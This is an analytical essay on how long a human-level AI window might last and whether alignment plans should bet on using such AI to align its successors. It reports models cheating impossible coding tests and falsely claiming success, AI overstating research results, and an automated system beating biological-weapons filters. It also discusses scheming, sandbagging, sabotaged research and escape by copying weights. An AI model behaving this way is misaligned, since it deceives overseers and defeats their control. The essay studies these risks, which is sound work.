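# Should alignment strategy assume that human-level AI will last only briefly?

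## What is the human-level window, and why do alignment plans depend on it?

Alignment is the problem of getting an AI system to do what the people in charge of it want. It concerns the system's motives, not its skill or morals. Under the definition in Transformer's *Can we ever trust AI to watch over itself?*, an aligned system may still be too stupid to succeed, and a system that faithfully runs a phishing attack for a scammer is aligned with the scammer. Developers have aligned their models largely by asking people to judge the models' answers and then training the models towards the answers people prefer. Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever argued in OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) that people will not be able to reliably supervise systems much smarter than themselves, so these methods will not carry over to superintelligence, meaning AI far better than the best human experts at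 nearly all intellectual work.

Developers still take the possibility of building superintelligence seriously, mainly because of scaling, which means training models with more computing power, more data and steadily better algorithms. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) reports that training compute had grown about fourfold a year for 14 years, and that better algorithms were doubling the effect of a given amount of compute every eight months. Shah and colleagues looked for a principled reason why progress should stop at human level and found none.

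The usual proposal for dealing with this is bootstrapping, which means using roughly human-level AI to do the research needed to align its more capable successors. Bootstrapping requires a human-level window, a period in which AI can do most alignment research about as well as skilled people but cannot yet escape human control. If AI becomes dangerous before it becomes useful, there is no such window. If the window lasts only two weeks, it will be of little use. Nobody knows how long it would last, and a window of months requires different preparations from a window of years.

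Joe Carlsmith's *Can we safely automate alignment research?* gives two reasons why people would stake so much on such a period instead of solving alignment themselves beforehand. The first is that once AI starts to speed up AI development, alignment research done by slow and scarce humans will probably fall behind. The second is that a safe AI researcher can be no harder to build than a safe superintelligence, since an aligned superintelligence could itself do alignment research safely. Carlsmith thinks the AI researcher is much easier to build, so people who could not build a safe superintelligence unaided might still be able to build an AI researcher that helps them do it. The comparison of difficulty holds up, but it leaves open whether anyone would have time to put the AI researcher to work.

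### The bootstrapping loop

*Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the UK's AI Security Institute, describes the loop as a series of systems numbered from Agent 0 upwards.

1. People align Agent 0 and satisfy themselves that it is not scheming, that is, not covertly pursuing a goal of its own.
2. Many copies of Agent 0 work alongside human researchers on methods for aligning Agent 1, the next and somewhat more capable system.
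3. The researchers check the results and combine the evidence into an estimate of the probability that Agent 1 is not scheming.
4. If the estimate is good enough, the developer deploys Agent 1, which joins the research workforce.
5. Agent 1 does for Agent 2 what Agent 0 did for Agent 1, and so on upwards, with people delegating a larger share of the work each time.

Somewhere along the way comes the handoff, the point at which people let AI systems run safety research and the development of later systems.

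Agent 0 has a fair chance of working out how to align a system slightly more capable than itself but a poor chance with one far more capable, so each step in capability has to be small. Small steps mean many rounds of alignment work, and each round takes calendar time for experiments, checking and training. If a round took three months, a one-year window would fit four.

Bowkis and colleagues worry most about checking the AI's work. Some research tasks are crisp, meaning that they have a clear test of success, as a mathematical proof does. Others are fuzzy and have no such test, so people must judge the result. Fuzzy tasks include deciding what a model's score on an honesty test implies about its successor, and combining ten pieces of evidence that all depend on the same assumption. An AI that isn't plotting anything can still produce work that looks right but is wrong, and current models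 do. On coding tasks that were impossible to complete, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 falsely reported success in 29% of samples.

Errors of this kind could pile up from round to round. In *OpenAI Launches Superalignment Taskforce*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi, compared the loop to a game of telephone in which the weaker party does the aligning at every stage. For example, if each of ten rounds had a 95% chance of going well, and no later round could repair an earlier failure, the chance that all ten went well would be 0.95^10, or about 60%. This result depends heavily on the assumption about repair. Supporters hope that each generation will be better at finding mistakes than the last, while Mowshowitz doubted that anyone could recover alignment once it was lost.

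### Where the window opens and closes

The window opens when AI becomes useful enough at alignment research. Leike, who then co-led OpenAI's alignment effort, told the podcaster Daniel Filan in *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023) that he pictured AI taking over one type of task after another while people concentrated on the rest. To get a great deal of work out of such a system, he wanted it to do 99% or 99.9% of the tasks. If AI does its share almost instantly and people do the remainder at their old pace, automating 90% of the work multiplies output by 10, automating 99% by 100, and automating 99.9% by 1,000. Most of the gain comes from automating the last few percent, which are likely to be the fuzzy tasks.

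The window closes when AI becomes too capable to control. Leike named some abilities that would worry him in a model, such as telling coherent lies, breaking through security to copy its own weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) to another computer, or talking an engineer into copying them. He proposed measuring how good a model is at these things and comparing that with how much the model helps alignment research.

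Carlsmith argued in an earlier essay, "AI for AI safety", for trying extremely hard to use AI labour to improve civilisation's capacity to handle the alignment problem. He called the condition in which this works a "sweet spot". For alignment research, this means that people get a large amount of good work out of AIs that cannot do catastrophic harm, even by means that their own research opens up. If the AIs might be scheming, people would need to catch sabotaged research, stop the AIs from deliberately underperforming and block their routes of escape. When the window closes therefore depends on people's defences as well as on the AI.

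The window has no sharp start or end, because AI's level of ability varies by task. In the October 2026 update to its Frontier Safety Roadmap, Anthropic reported that it had paid outside experts to find ways past the filters that stop its models from helping with biological weapons, and had then given an automated system the same job. Across 24 pairings of a question with a version of the filter, the system beat the best human submission in 23 and matched it in the other. It took one or two days, while the experts had taken weeks to months. Yet Anthropic thought early 2027 was the soonest that AI might be able to take over the whole job of a large, top-tier research team. So in October 2026 the window was already open for the filter task but not for the work of a whole research team.

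The window could be useless for alignment if AI gains abilities in the wrong order. Ajeya Cotra, a senior advisor at the grantmaker Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), told Rob Wiblin on the 80,000 Hours podcast that AI might become superb at AI development while staying poor at everything else, including safety research. People would then know for six months or a year that superintelligence was coming but have no useful AI help to prepare for it. Wiblin objected that such a narrow system would not itself be dangerous. Cotra answered that it might find a training method that quickly produced a dangerous one. She was somewhat reassured that much safety research closely resembles ordinary machine-learning research, and that her friends who do it already get large speedups from AI.

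People disagree about whether there is a window at all. Mowshowitz thought the target was narrow and easy to miss in either direction, and doubted that "human-level" describes any real AI, because an AI's strengths are so uneven. Transformer quotes Carlsmith as saying that AI capable and empowered enough to help with safety would also be in a position to disempower humanity, so people need a substantial amount of alignment before they start. But Carlsmith also expects that an AI able to seize control could do alignment research at the level of top experts, partly because it would need to align its own successors. So somebody would probably have a capable enough system for at least some period before any loss of control. I don't think this argument sets a minimum length for that period, and it doesn't ensure that the system's owners could get honest work out of it.

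### Opening date, length and amount of work

Three quantities are easy to confuse: when the window opens, how long it lasts in calendar time, and how much alignment research gets done in it. Forecasts of when human-level AI will arrive, usually called timelines, concern only the opening date. The window's length depends on takeoff speed, which is how quickly AI then goes from roughly human level to superintelligence. A window that opens late can still be short. Cotra told Wiblin that AI better than any human expert at all remote computer work would probably come in the early 2030s, but she thought the time from automated AI research to uncontrollable superintelligence might by default be only 12 months.

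A short window can also contain a lot of work. In Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 did 800 hours of research in five days, which would take a person 20 weeks at 40 hours a week. The copies were looking for better ways to train a strong model using a weaker one as its teacher, a stand-in for people supervising AI smarter than themselves. They closed 97% of the performance gap between the two models, while two human researchers had closed 23% in seven days. But when Anthropic tried the best method on a full-scale production model, it found no statistically significant improvement. Hours of AI research are therefore a poor measure of progress unless the results also hold in other settings.

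A short window can contain more alignment work than a long one, because the amount of work is the window's length multiplied by the number of AI copies assigned to alignment and by their speed relative to a human researcher.

| | Length | AI copies | Speed | Work in researcher-years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short window | 6 months | 2,000 | 10 times human | 10,000 |
| Long window | 3 years | 500 | 2 times human | 3,000 |

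The short window produces more than three times as much work as the long one. Now suppose that people must check every result before anyone relies on it, and can check 800 researcher-years of output in a calendar year. The short window then yields 400 researcher-years of checked work and the long one 2,400, so the order reverses. The value of a brief window therefore depends largely on whether the scarce input is AI labour or something tied to the calendar, such as human judgement or the time a training run takes.

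### From OpenAI's announcement to later plans

OpenAI publicly adopted bootstrapping as its alignment strategy in July 2023. Its Superalignment team planned to build "a roughly human-level automated alignment researcher", run it on vast amounts of computing power, and use it to align superintelligence step by step. The company gave the team four years and promised it a fifth of the computing power it had already secured. Even then, Leike thought the window might be short. He told Filan that a fast takeoff was reasonably likely, and that automated researchers doing thousands of years' worth of work every week would be a good way to keep up with one. The team has since broken up, and Leike now leads alignment science at Anthropic.

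Google DeepMind relies less on the idea. In April 2025, Shah and colleagues described automation as a way to accelerate alignment research, not as their primary aim. They still believed that AI would eventually have to do the vast majority of the intellectual work in AI safety, and they expected the transition to bring higher risk and require people to make decisions quickly. They assumed that AI's abilities would grow fairly smoothly with computing power, data and research effort, but deliberately assumed nothing about how quickly this would happen in calendar time. In the example above, their approach would depend on enough work getting done between one level of ability and the next, even if the interval lasted only weeks.

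Anthropic has begun to test the loop. In *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* (August 2026), the company wrote that it might want Claude to align its stronger successors directly once Claude is better at alignment research than the best people. As a trial, it gave Claude Sonnet 5 an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet been through most of its alignment training. Within 60 hours, Sonnet 5 had tried over 50 solutions and closed 65% of the distance to a perfect score on the alignment tests, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8. The trial was a small-scale version of one round of the loop, on problems with a numerical score. Anthropic did not test whether the improvement would survive extensive further training on other tasks, and in the wider study it found attempts at cheating in 39 of about 1,600 research transcripts.

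Cotra told Wiblin that the published safety plans of all three companies have AI taking on more and more of the safety work. She said this approach makes sense only if there is a period when AI transforms safety research but is not yet uncontrollably powerful. People must be able to see that period coming, and it must last at least six months or a year even without a drastic slowdown. The approach would fail if AI went from some threshold of generality to superintelligence within days or weeks. Six months or a year is only the minimum for the plan to be worth trying. Cotra thinks 12 months is not enough time to get everything in order, and she hopes developers will pause just before AI becomes uncontrollably powerful.

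Developers and funders have to decide how long a window to prepare for. Those who follow a brief-window plan prepare for a window of about a year or less, and give up projects that would help only in a longer one. Those who follow a hedged plan divide their effort among several possible lengths, knowing that some of it will go toward lengths that don't occur.

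## How long is the window likely to last?

The choice between the two plans depends partly on how long the window is likely to last. We can make a rough estimate from only two numbers: how much progress separates the AI that opens the window from the AI that closes it, and how fast AI research moves in between.

window length = remaining capability gap ÷ speed-up from automated AI research

The gap is measured in years of progress at the pace of the early 2020s, when people did nearly all the research. If the gap is six years and automated research makes progress four times as fast, the window lasts 18 months.

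Six years is only an illustration, but there is some reason to choose it. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), a paper from the research group Forethought, notes that OpenAI took three years to get from GPT-2 to ChatGPT and three more to get to its reasoning model o3. Effective compute (computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms using it) has grown about tenfold a year, so six years of progress is a millionfold increase. The paper cites an estimate by the researcher Ryan Greenblatt that another millionfold increase could take a company from 30,000 AIs at the level of top experts, each thinking at 30 times human speed, to 30 million superintelligent AIs thinking at 120 times human speed.

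Forethought's speed-up figures can't be used directly to calculate how much the window shortens, because they cover only software, meaning algorithms, data and everything else besides added computing power. Forethought assumes that software has supplied half of recent progress and compute the other half. So if software progress becomes eight times as fast while the stock of chips stays fixed, overall progress becomes only four times as fast. If compute also keeps growing at its old rate, overall progress becomes four and a half times as fast.

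| Speed-up in software | Overall pace, compute fixed | Time to cross a six-year gap | Overall pace, compute still growing | Time to cross a six-year gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 1 times | 6 years | 1.5 times | 4 years |
| 8 times | 4 times | 18 months | 4.5 times | 16 months |
| 32 times | 16 times | 4.5 months | 16.5 times | 4.4 months |

Someone who simply divided six years by eight would get nine months, which is half the right answer with compute fixed.

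The speed-up will probably change during the window, so a better estimate splits the gap into stages. Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025) did this in *Takeoff Forecast* for AI 2027, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research in 2027. They asked how long human researchers would need for each stage without AI help or extra computing power. Their median guesses were 4 years from a superhuman coder to an AI that matches the best human AI researcher, 19 more years to an AI vastly better at research than any human, and 95 more to superintelligence. They put the speed-up at 5 times when the superhuman coder arrives, then 25, 250 and 2,000 times at the three later milestones.

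In the middle stage, 19 years of human work would take nine months at 25 times the human pace and four weeks at 250 times. The speed-up rises from 25 to 250 during the stage, and the median dates put the stage's length at about four months. All 118 years of human work fit into roughly 13 months.

The 118 years and the six years measure different things. Kokotajlo and Lifland count years of human work that gets steadily harder with no new chips, and they pair those years with very large speed-ups. Combining the gap from one model with the speed-up from another therefore gives meaningless results. For example, 118 years at Forethought's fourfold pace would give a window of about 30 years, and six years at Kokotajlo and Lifland's 250-fold pace would give nine days.

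### Forethought's model

The Forethought paper models a software intelligence explosion, in which AI accelerates its own progress by improving AI algorithms and data, without needing more chips. The model starts when AI has fully automated AI research. In the paper's example, a company replaces each human researcher with 30 equally capable AIs thinking at 30 times human speed, giving it 900 times as much research labour as before. The model holds computing power fixed and assumes that nobody pauses to check whether the next system is safe. Better software then provides more AI labour, which improves the software further.

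Progress speeds up by far less than 900 times, because researchers need chips for their experiments and many researchers working in parallel duplicate one another's work. In the authors' economic model, having 30 times as many researchers makes progress 2.8 times as fast, and having them think 30 times as fast multiplies that by 5.5, for a total speed-up of about 15 times. The authors also drew on a survey of five AI researchers, whose answers implied a software speed-up of 10 times when the question was direct and 28 times when it covered each source of the speed-up separately. They settled on a median of 8 times, with a range of 2 to 32. Their median is lower than the model and survey figures partly because weaker AI would already have found the easiest improvements.

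What happens after the initial jump depends on an equation from the economics of growth:

dS/dt = a × (L^α × C^(1−α))^λ × S^(1−β)

Here S is the level of software, L is the AI labour working on it, C is the compute for experiments and a is a constant. The exponent α, about 0.5, is the weight of labour relative to experiments. The exponent λ, about 0.6, allows for the waste when many researchers work at once, and β, about 0.25, for improvements getting harder to find. Because AI does the research, L grows in proportion to S, while C stays fixed. It follows that

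next doubling time of software = last doubling time × 2^(β − αλ)

The authors define the returns to research, r, as αλ/β. This is the number of times software doubles when people or AIs double the total research effort put into it. If r is above 1, the exponent is negative and each doubling takes less time than the one before, because the extra AI labour from each improvement more than makes up for the next improvement being harder to find. If r is below 1, the extra labour doesn't make up for that difficulty.

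The assumed range for r is 0.4 to 3.6, with a median of 1.2. With α and λ at their central values, each doubling takes about 3% less time than the last at the median, 37% more at the bottom of the range, and 14% less at the top. Over ten doublings, ignoring any limits, research would slow to less than a twentieth of its starting pace at the bottom of the range and speed up more than fourfold at the top.

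Software can't improve forever, so the model needs a ceiling. The paper's guess is that training an AI able to automate research would take about 10,000 times as much computation as a human brain uses in a lifetime of learning, give or take a factor of 100. It then adds 4 to 10 orders of magnitude (factors of ten) for improvements on the brain, such as better data, longer training and better learning algorithms. The total is 6 to 16 orders of magnitude, equivalent to 6 to 16 years of progress at the recent pace. In the model, r falls steadily to zero as software approaches the ceiling. Starting from 1.2, it drops below 1 after a sixth of the distance, or about two orders of magnitude in the median case. Progress then stops accelerating, having sped up only modestly. So for middling inputs, the window's length depends much more on the initial speed-up than on any runaway process.

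The authors ran the model many times with inputs drawn from these ranges.

| Progress achieved | Chance that it fits into one year | Chance that it fits into four months |
|---|---|---|
| 3 years or more | 57% | 41% |
| 10 years or more | 18% | 12% |

These are years of overall progress, so fitting three of them into one year means making six years of software progress in that year. When the model included AI gradually speeding up research before full automation, the chance of fitting ten years of overall progress into one rose to 32%.

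The results imply that a three-year gap has a 57% chance of closing within a year of full automation, and a ten-year gap an 18% chance. In this model, a human-level window of under a year is therefore a serious possibility, and likely if the gap is small, but far from certain. Most of the runs that fit three years of progress into one year also fit it into four months, which is more worrying for anyone planning around a year-long window.

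One objection is that the inputs are largely guesswork, and that a simulation makes them look better founded than they are. The estimate of the ceiling includes a factor of 3 to 30 for fundamental improvements on the brain's learning algorithm, and critics have asked why it couldn't be 300, or 3 million. The authors reply that the model is only a few lines of code, that stating the inputs lets others substitute their own, and that some inputs rest on evidence. They concede that the ceiling is especially speculative and that a wider range would put more weight on dramatic explosions.

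Their defence supports the method better than it supports the percentages. The estimate of r starts from a measured value of 1.4, for computer vision. They double it because better software also makes AI more capable, then raise it to about 4 for improvements made after the main training run. They lower it to 3 because compute is fixed, to 1.7 because the scale of the hardware is fixed, and to 1.2 because returns should worsen over time. Without the doubling for capability, the estimate would be below 0.9 even before the last step, and research would slow down instead of accelerating. They say that nobody should trust the exact numbers. They are more confident that progress over a year could easily be more than 3 times as fast as before and might be more than 10 times as fast, but won't be 30 times as fast without a major change in how AI works.

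### How fast the loop can turn

The growth equation assumes that research is continuous, with every small improvement immediately adding to the labour that produces the next. The philosopher Toby Ord shows in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) how much this assumption matters. Models of this kind reduce to dA/dt = k × A^m, where A is capability and k and m are constants. If m is above 1, capability reaches infinity at a finite date. Forethought's central values make m equal to 1.05, so only the ceiling keeps capability finite in its model.

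In practice, a company has to design a model, train it and put it to work before it can help build the next one. Ord calls the length of this cycle the generation time. Capability can reach infinity by a given date only if infinitely many cycles fit in before then, so the generation time has to shrink quickly towards zero. The AI theorist Ray Solomonoff imagined AIs that double the speed of the chips they run on, taking two years for the first doubling, one for the second, six months for the third and so on. Infinitely many doublings then fit into four years. But if no doubling can take less than three months, the doublings take 24, 12, 6, 3, 3, 3 months and so on, and the speed never reaches infinity.

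Ord thinks a minimum of this kind is likely. Redesigning the software around a model may take seconds, but training a new model takes months and replacing the machines that make chips takes decades. The quick loops soon run out of improvements if nothing else changes, so growth might accelerate while AI takes over the research, then settle at a high but steady rate before levelling off.

A minimum generation time lengthens the window less than one might hope, because reaching superintelligence takes a finite amount of progress and so doesn't require infinite growth. If each generation were worth a year of ordinary progress and took two months, a company would cross a six-year gap in a year. Ord makes the same point about a simple tenfold speed-up, which would deliver a decade of progress every year without changing the shape of the curve. At that rate, the six-year gap would take about seven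 months to cross.

Forethought ran a version of its model in which AI has to use some of its gains to shorten training runs, and the results hardly changed. In that version, however, training runs can keep getting shorter for as long as progress accelerates, and Ord doubts that they can. Outsiders could at least learn about generation time in advance, and Ord suggests requiring the leading companies to report it.

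It is harder to say what sets the minimum. The Google DeepMind report *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, June 2026) lists seven things that might slow the path from human-level AI to superintelligence. Developers could run short of good training data, or of money, energy and chips. Today's kind of neural network could prove insufficient, or be unable to form concepts that humans don't already have. Research could get harder, developers could lack ways to evaluate superhuman work, and governments or companies could deliberately slow progress. The report doesn't forecast how long the transition will take, and it treats the strength of each obstacle as an open question.

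They do think research getting harder may be only a minor obstacle. Keeping chips improving at their historical rate takes about 18 times as many researchers as it did in the 1970s. With effective compute growing tenfold a year, a company could run 18 times as many AI researchers for the same money after little more than a year. The lack of evaluations looks more serious, because AI can't keep improving itself without a reliable signal of what counts as better. This obstacle would lengthen the window, but it would also hinder alignment research, which depends on the same ability to judge what is better.

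Another route to a long window runs through computing power. *Twenty Years from RSI to Takeoff*, an online essay whose title uses the abbreviation for recursive self-improvement, starts from the observation that today's AIs reason quickly but learn slowly. They gain deep new skills only when someone trains the next model, which takes weeks or months and depends mainly on chips. The essay then sets out a timetable:

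1. AI automates the building of its successors between 2028 and 2032, just as the growth of computing power slows for lack of chip-making machines and skilled labour.
2. The resulting AIs make robots generally useful by 2030 to 2034.
3. Human industry converts to making robots, and by 2034 to 2039 the automated part can build as much computing power as the human part.
4. Automated industry doubles every year and reaches a thousand times that scale by 2044 to 2050. Training cycles become a thousand times faster, and AI soon finds whatever breakthroughs it still lacks.

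The twenty years is an upper limit. According to the essay, the missing breakthrough could come at any time, and there is a 50% chance of takeoff by 2032. One commenter objected that a temporary shortage of factory space won't end the growth of computing power, since chips keep getting faster and other manufacturers can catch up. The author replied that transistors no longer shrink much, so output depends on the supply of chip-making machines. Even if the author is right about chips, the human-level window might not last twenty years, because large numbers of slow-learning AIs that think at over a hundred times human speed could become too hard to control well before they became superintelligent.

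### Arrival and duration

Many forecasts that people quote in arguments about the window's length predict when AI will reach a certain level of ability, rather than how long it will stay there. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote *Q3.5 Timelines Update* on behalf of the AI Futures Project, the group behind AI 2027. In November 2026 they all forecast that an AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed down. They gave a 35–65% chance that AI better than top human experts at virtually all tasks would arrive before 2028.

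Together, the two arrival forecasts imply something about how long the window will last. If the second kind of AI arrives before 2028, both must arrive within little more than a year from now. These forecasters therefore give substantial odds to a gap of only months between the two milestones. AI that outperforms every expert hasn't necessarily escaped control, so the window could last somewhat longer.

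The group's forecast arrival dates have changed a lot in a short time. The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’* reported that an update at the end of December 2025 forecast superintelligence in 2034. In August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) wrote in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their forecasts had barely changed. Three months later, the forecasts moved sharply to 2027, largely because of one report about progress at Anthropic. In *Quickly, There’s No Time*, Mowshowitz agreed with the direction of the change but put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%.

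The economist and AI researcher Ege Erdil expects a much later arrival. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, a debate Dwarkesh Patel published in November 2026, Erdil gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would yield AI better than any human expert before 2029. His median date for full automation was 2040. Neither figure is an estimate of how long the window would last once it opened. However, the Forethought paper cites Erdil and Matthew Barnett (2025) as doubting that a software intelligence explosion would last for more than one order of magnitude of algorithmic progress, which is worth about a year of progress at the ordinary pace. If that pace then resumed, a gap worth six years of ordinary progress would take another five years to cross.

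Cotra's default forecast is that the window will last 12 months, starting in the early 2030s. She told Wiblin that the 10, 20 or 30 years of progress people had expected might come in a year or two, or even in six months. Ten years of progress in two is a fivefold speed-up. Thirty years in six months is a sixtyfold speed-up, which is well beyond what researchers at Forethought think possible without a major change in how AI works.

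| Forecast | What it concerns | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | Arrival | AI better than the best human AI researchers probably in 2027 |
| Erdil, November 2026 | Arrival | Median of 2040 for full automation |
| Cotra, speaking to Wiblin | Arrival and duration | Early 2030s, then about 12 months |
| Kokotajlo and Lifland, April 2025 | Duration from a superhuman coder | About a year, with an 80% range from 3 months to over 70 years |
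| Forethought, August 2025 | Duration after full automation | 57% chance that three years of progress fit into one |
| *Twenty Years from RSI to Takeoff* | Duration, upper limit | About 20 years |

The durations start from different points. A superhuman coder comes before full automation of research, and AI may be useful for alignment before either.

### Has the window already opened?

The report that changed the AI Futures Project's forecasts came from METR, a nonprofit that assesses risks from AI. METR spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and published its findings on November 5, 2026. Rodriguez recounts in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that METR found Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR's best guess was that about 80% of the speed-up came from Anthropic's use of its own AI. Anthropic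 removed most of the evidence for that figure from the public version, so readers have to rely heavily on METR's judgement.

This speed-up applies to overall progress, unlike Forethought's, so it can go directly into the formula. A six-year gap would take three years at twice the ordinary pace, two years at three times and about four and a half at 1.3 times. These estimates are too long if the speed-up keeps growing, as METR thinks it may. They could also be too short, because METR measured progress on well-defined tasks whose results are easy to check, and progress on other work may be slower.

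People still direct the research. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that most of the acceleration comes from researchers using AI as an assistant, and that staff with access to the strongest internal model reported being about 12 times as productive. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR considered those reports very weak evidence, partly because making individuals faster doesn't speed up a whole company to the same degree. In ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish summarises METR's view that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to training on its own.

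Two tests of AI working alone had similar results. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), the research group Epoch AI asked models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they had not seen. After thousands of dollars of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, and both overstated their results. Two newer models did better without fully solving the task, but they already knew of the method. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues reported that AI agents did all the engineering on two unpublished research questions, but the researchers who had originally worked on those questions rejected both results.

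Lifland and colleagues' model suggests a stronger conclusion. In the median run among those that matched METR's estimate, AI already had the research taste of a median human researcher by September 2026. Research taste, the ability to choose promising ideas and experiments, is close to what Epoch AI tested. The findings may not strictly conflict, since METR's data included three internal models better than any the public had seen. But Epoch AI's result deserves more weight on this point because it comes from a direct test of taste, while the model estimates taste from the speed of progress.

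The window is therefore open for engineering and for research with a clear measure of success. There is no good public evidence that it has opened for inventing methods and judging results, which make up much of alignment research. Cotra, who now works at METR, nonetheless thinks some of the window's time is already being used up. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes her as saying that Anthropic appears to have crossed its own threshold for dramatic acceleration, which is two years of progress in one. If AI speeds up its own development before it can help much with fuzzy tasks, the useful part of the window will be shorter than these estimates suggest.

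### From a few months to twenty years

Informed estimates range from about three months to about twenty years. People who expect automated research to accelerate itself mostly give central estimates of around a year, and six to 18 months is a common range. Expecting a shortage of chips, experiments or ideas to hold it back implies a window of several years or more. The evidence favours taking windows of a few months seriously without treating them as the only likely case.

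More measurement won't necessarily narrow the range soon. The returns to research could be above or below 1, and a small error in the estimate can change whether progress is forecast to accelerate at all. Ord points out that no stretch of past data can settle how an explosion will end. Even monthly growth of 10%, then 20%, then 30% would fit several different futures. The most important obstacles may also appear only once AI is doing most of the research. A deliberate slowdown would change the answer too, for reasons no growth model covers. METR saw no sign of a major obstacle to progress over the next 12 months, but Infobae reports that METR has no confidence in that conclusion and that its understanding of the possible obstacles changed several times during its 11 weeks at Anthropic.

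## Should short windows count for more than their probability?

The effort a brief window deserves depends on its probability and on leverage, which is how much a unit of effort improves the outcome if that scenario happens. A scenario with a 10% chance deserves priority over one with a 90% chance if effort does more than nine times as much good in the less likely scenario.

Owen Cotton-Barratt, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, and Toby Ord argued in *Strategic considerations about different speeds of AI takeoff* (2014) that leverage is much higher if takeoff is fast. They measured takeoff from near-human-level AI to AI that far exceeds people in almost all areas, which is close to the length of the human-level window. If this takes years or decades, the danger will look imminent to many people, and society might put as much work into it as into climate change.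 They thought this could mean hundreds of times as much safety work as had been done before. The work would also be better targeted, because researchers would know much more about the systems they had to make safe.

If takeoff takes months or less, most of that help never comes. Work done today is then a large share of all the work ever done, so Cotton-Barratt and Ord concluded that safety researchers should generally focus on fast takeoff. They limited this advice to technical research because broader strategy may affect how fast takeoff is.

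### The 1% threshold

The argument becomes exact if returns are logarithmic, meaning that each doubling of total work adds the same amount to the chance of success. One extra unit of work then adds c/x to that chance, where x is the total work and c is a constant. Let p be the probability of a brief window, and suppose people do W units of work if the window is brief and 100W if it is long.

value of a unit aimed at a brief window = p × c/W

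value of a unit aimed at a long window = (1 − p) × c/(100W)

Aiming at the brief window is better whenever p is above 1/101, or about 1%. If p is 10%, it is 11 times better. More generally, if a long window gets k times as much work as a brief one, the threshold is 1/(k + 1).

Cotton-Barratt gave a reason to expect logarithmic returns in an essay on problems of unknown difficulty. In his model, a problem stays unsolved until the total work reaches some threshold, and then it is solved completely. Nobody knows even the order of magnitude of the threshold, so it is about as likely to lie between 1,000 and 2,000 researcher-years as between 100,000 and 200,000. If it lies somewhere between x and y, then

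chance of success with z units of work = ln(z/x) ÷ ln(y/x)

Suppose x is 100 researcher-years and y is a million. Going from 1,000 to 2,000 researcher-years adds 7.5 percentage points to the chance of success, and so does going from 100,000 to 200,000. The second increase takes 100 times as much work, so each researcher-year in it adds a hundredth as much to the chance of success.

The 1% threshold is therefore sound arithmetic, given its premises. The premises are much weaker than the arithmetic.

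### How much more work would a long window bring?

In a 2022 essay, *Takeoff speeds have a huge effect on what it means to work on AI x-risk*, Buck Shlegeris of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research argued that takeoff speed changes who does alignment research. In a fast takeoff, the risk of AI seizing control never looks much more obvious than it does now, so people who already worry about it do most of this research. In a slow takeoff, many alignment problems appear first in weaker systems, and companies work on them for commercial reasons. In that case, he suggested, people worried about catastrophe should look for the parts of the problem that companies will miss.

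In *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* (2022), the independent alignment researcher John Wentworth gave a reason to doubt that so much commercial work would help. Engineers usually make things safe by trying them out and fixing what breaks. If this is enough for alignment, people will probably survive anyway, so most of the danger is in cases where trial and error fails, for example because an AI has learned to hide its faults. A long window could attract much work on visible faults and very little on hidden ones. If only a twentieth of the extra work were relevant, 100 times as much total work would include only about six times as much relevant work, and the threshold would rise from 1% to 14%.

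Bootstrapping weakens the premise further. In 2014, people would have done the extra work in a slow takeoff, but under a bootstrapping plan AI does most of it, and a short window can contain more AI work than a long one. The table applies the 1/(k + 1) rule to the earlier example of a six-month and a three-year window, with and without the limit on how much people can check. The last row adds 5,000 researcher-years (also an invented figure) of work that people finish before either window opens.

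| What counts as work | Total, brief window | Total, long window | Brief window deserves priority above |
|---|---|---|---|
| The original argument, in units of W | 1 | 100 | 1% |
| All AI research | 10,000 | 3,000 | 77% |
| Checked AI research only | 400 | 2,400 | 14% |
| Checked AI research and earlier work | 5,400 | 7,400 | 42% |

If AI labour counts in full, short windows should get less weight than their probability, because plenty of work gets done in them. If human checking is the bottleneck, they should get more weight, but about six times more rather than 100. Work done before the window opens is available however long the window lasts, so it narrows the gap in total work between short and long windows. Short windows therefore have a much smaller advantage than Cotton-Barratt and Ord's argument suggests.

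### Windows too short to use

Leverage can't keep rising as the window shrinks. Cotton-Barratt noted that logarithmic returns fail when part of a problem takes a fixed and predictable amount of work. Suppose that aligning a superintelligence took at least 1,000 researcher-years of checked work. A window that yielded 400 would be too short, and one more researcher-year wouldn't change that. Extra effort does the most good in windows that yield close to the amount required. In a two-week window, preparation would hardly help unless it had almost solved the problem already.

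A brief-window plan should therefore count only the windows that are long enough to use. If the capability gap is three years, Forethought's simulation implies a 57% chance of a window under a year and a 41% chance of one under four months. If four months is too short for bootstrapping, the chance of a brief but usable window is only 16%, compared with 43% for a window longer than a year.

With sixfold leverage, the brief usable window is still about twice as important as the long one (0.16 × 6 = 0.96, against 0.43). With the leverage of 1.4 implied by the last row of the table, the long window is about twice as important. The four-month minimum for a usable window is a guess, and a longer minimum, such as Cotra's six months or a year, would make the brief window less important still.

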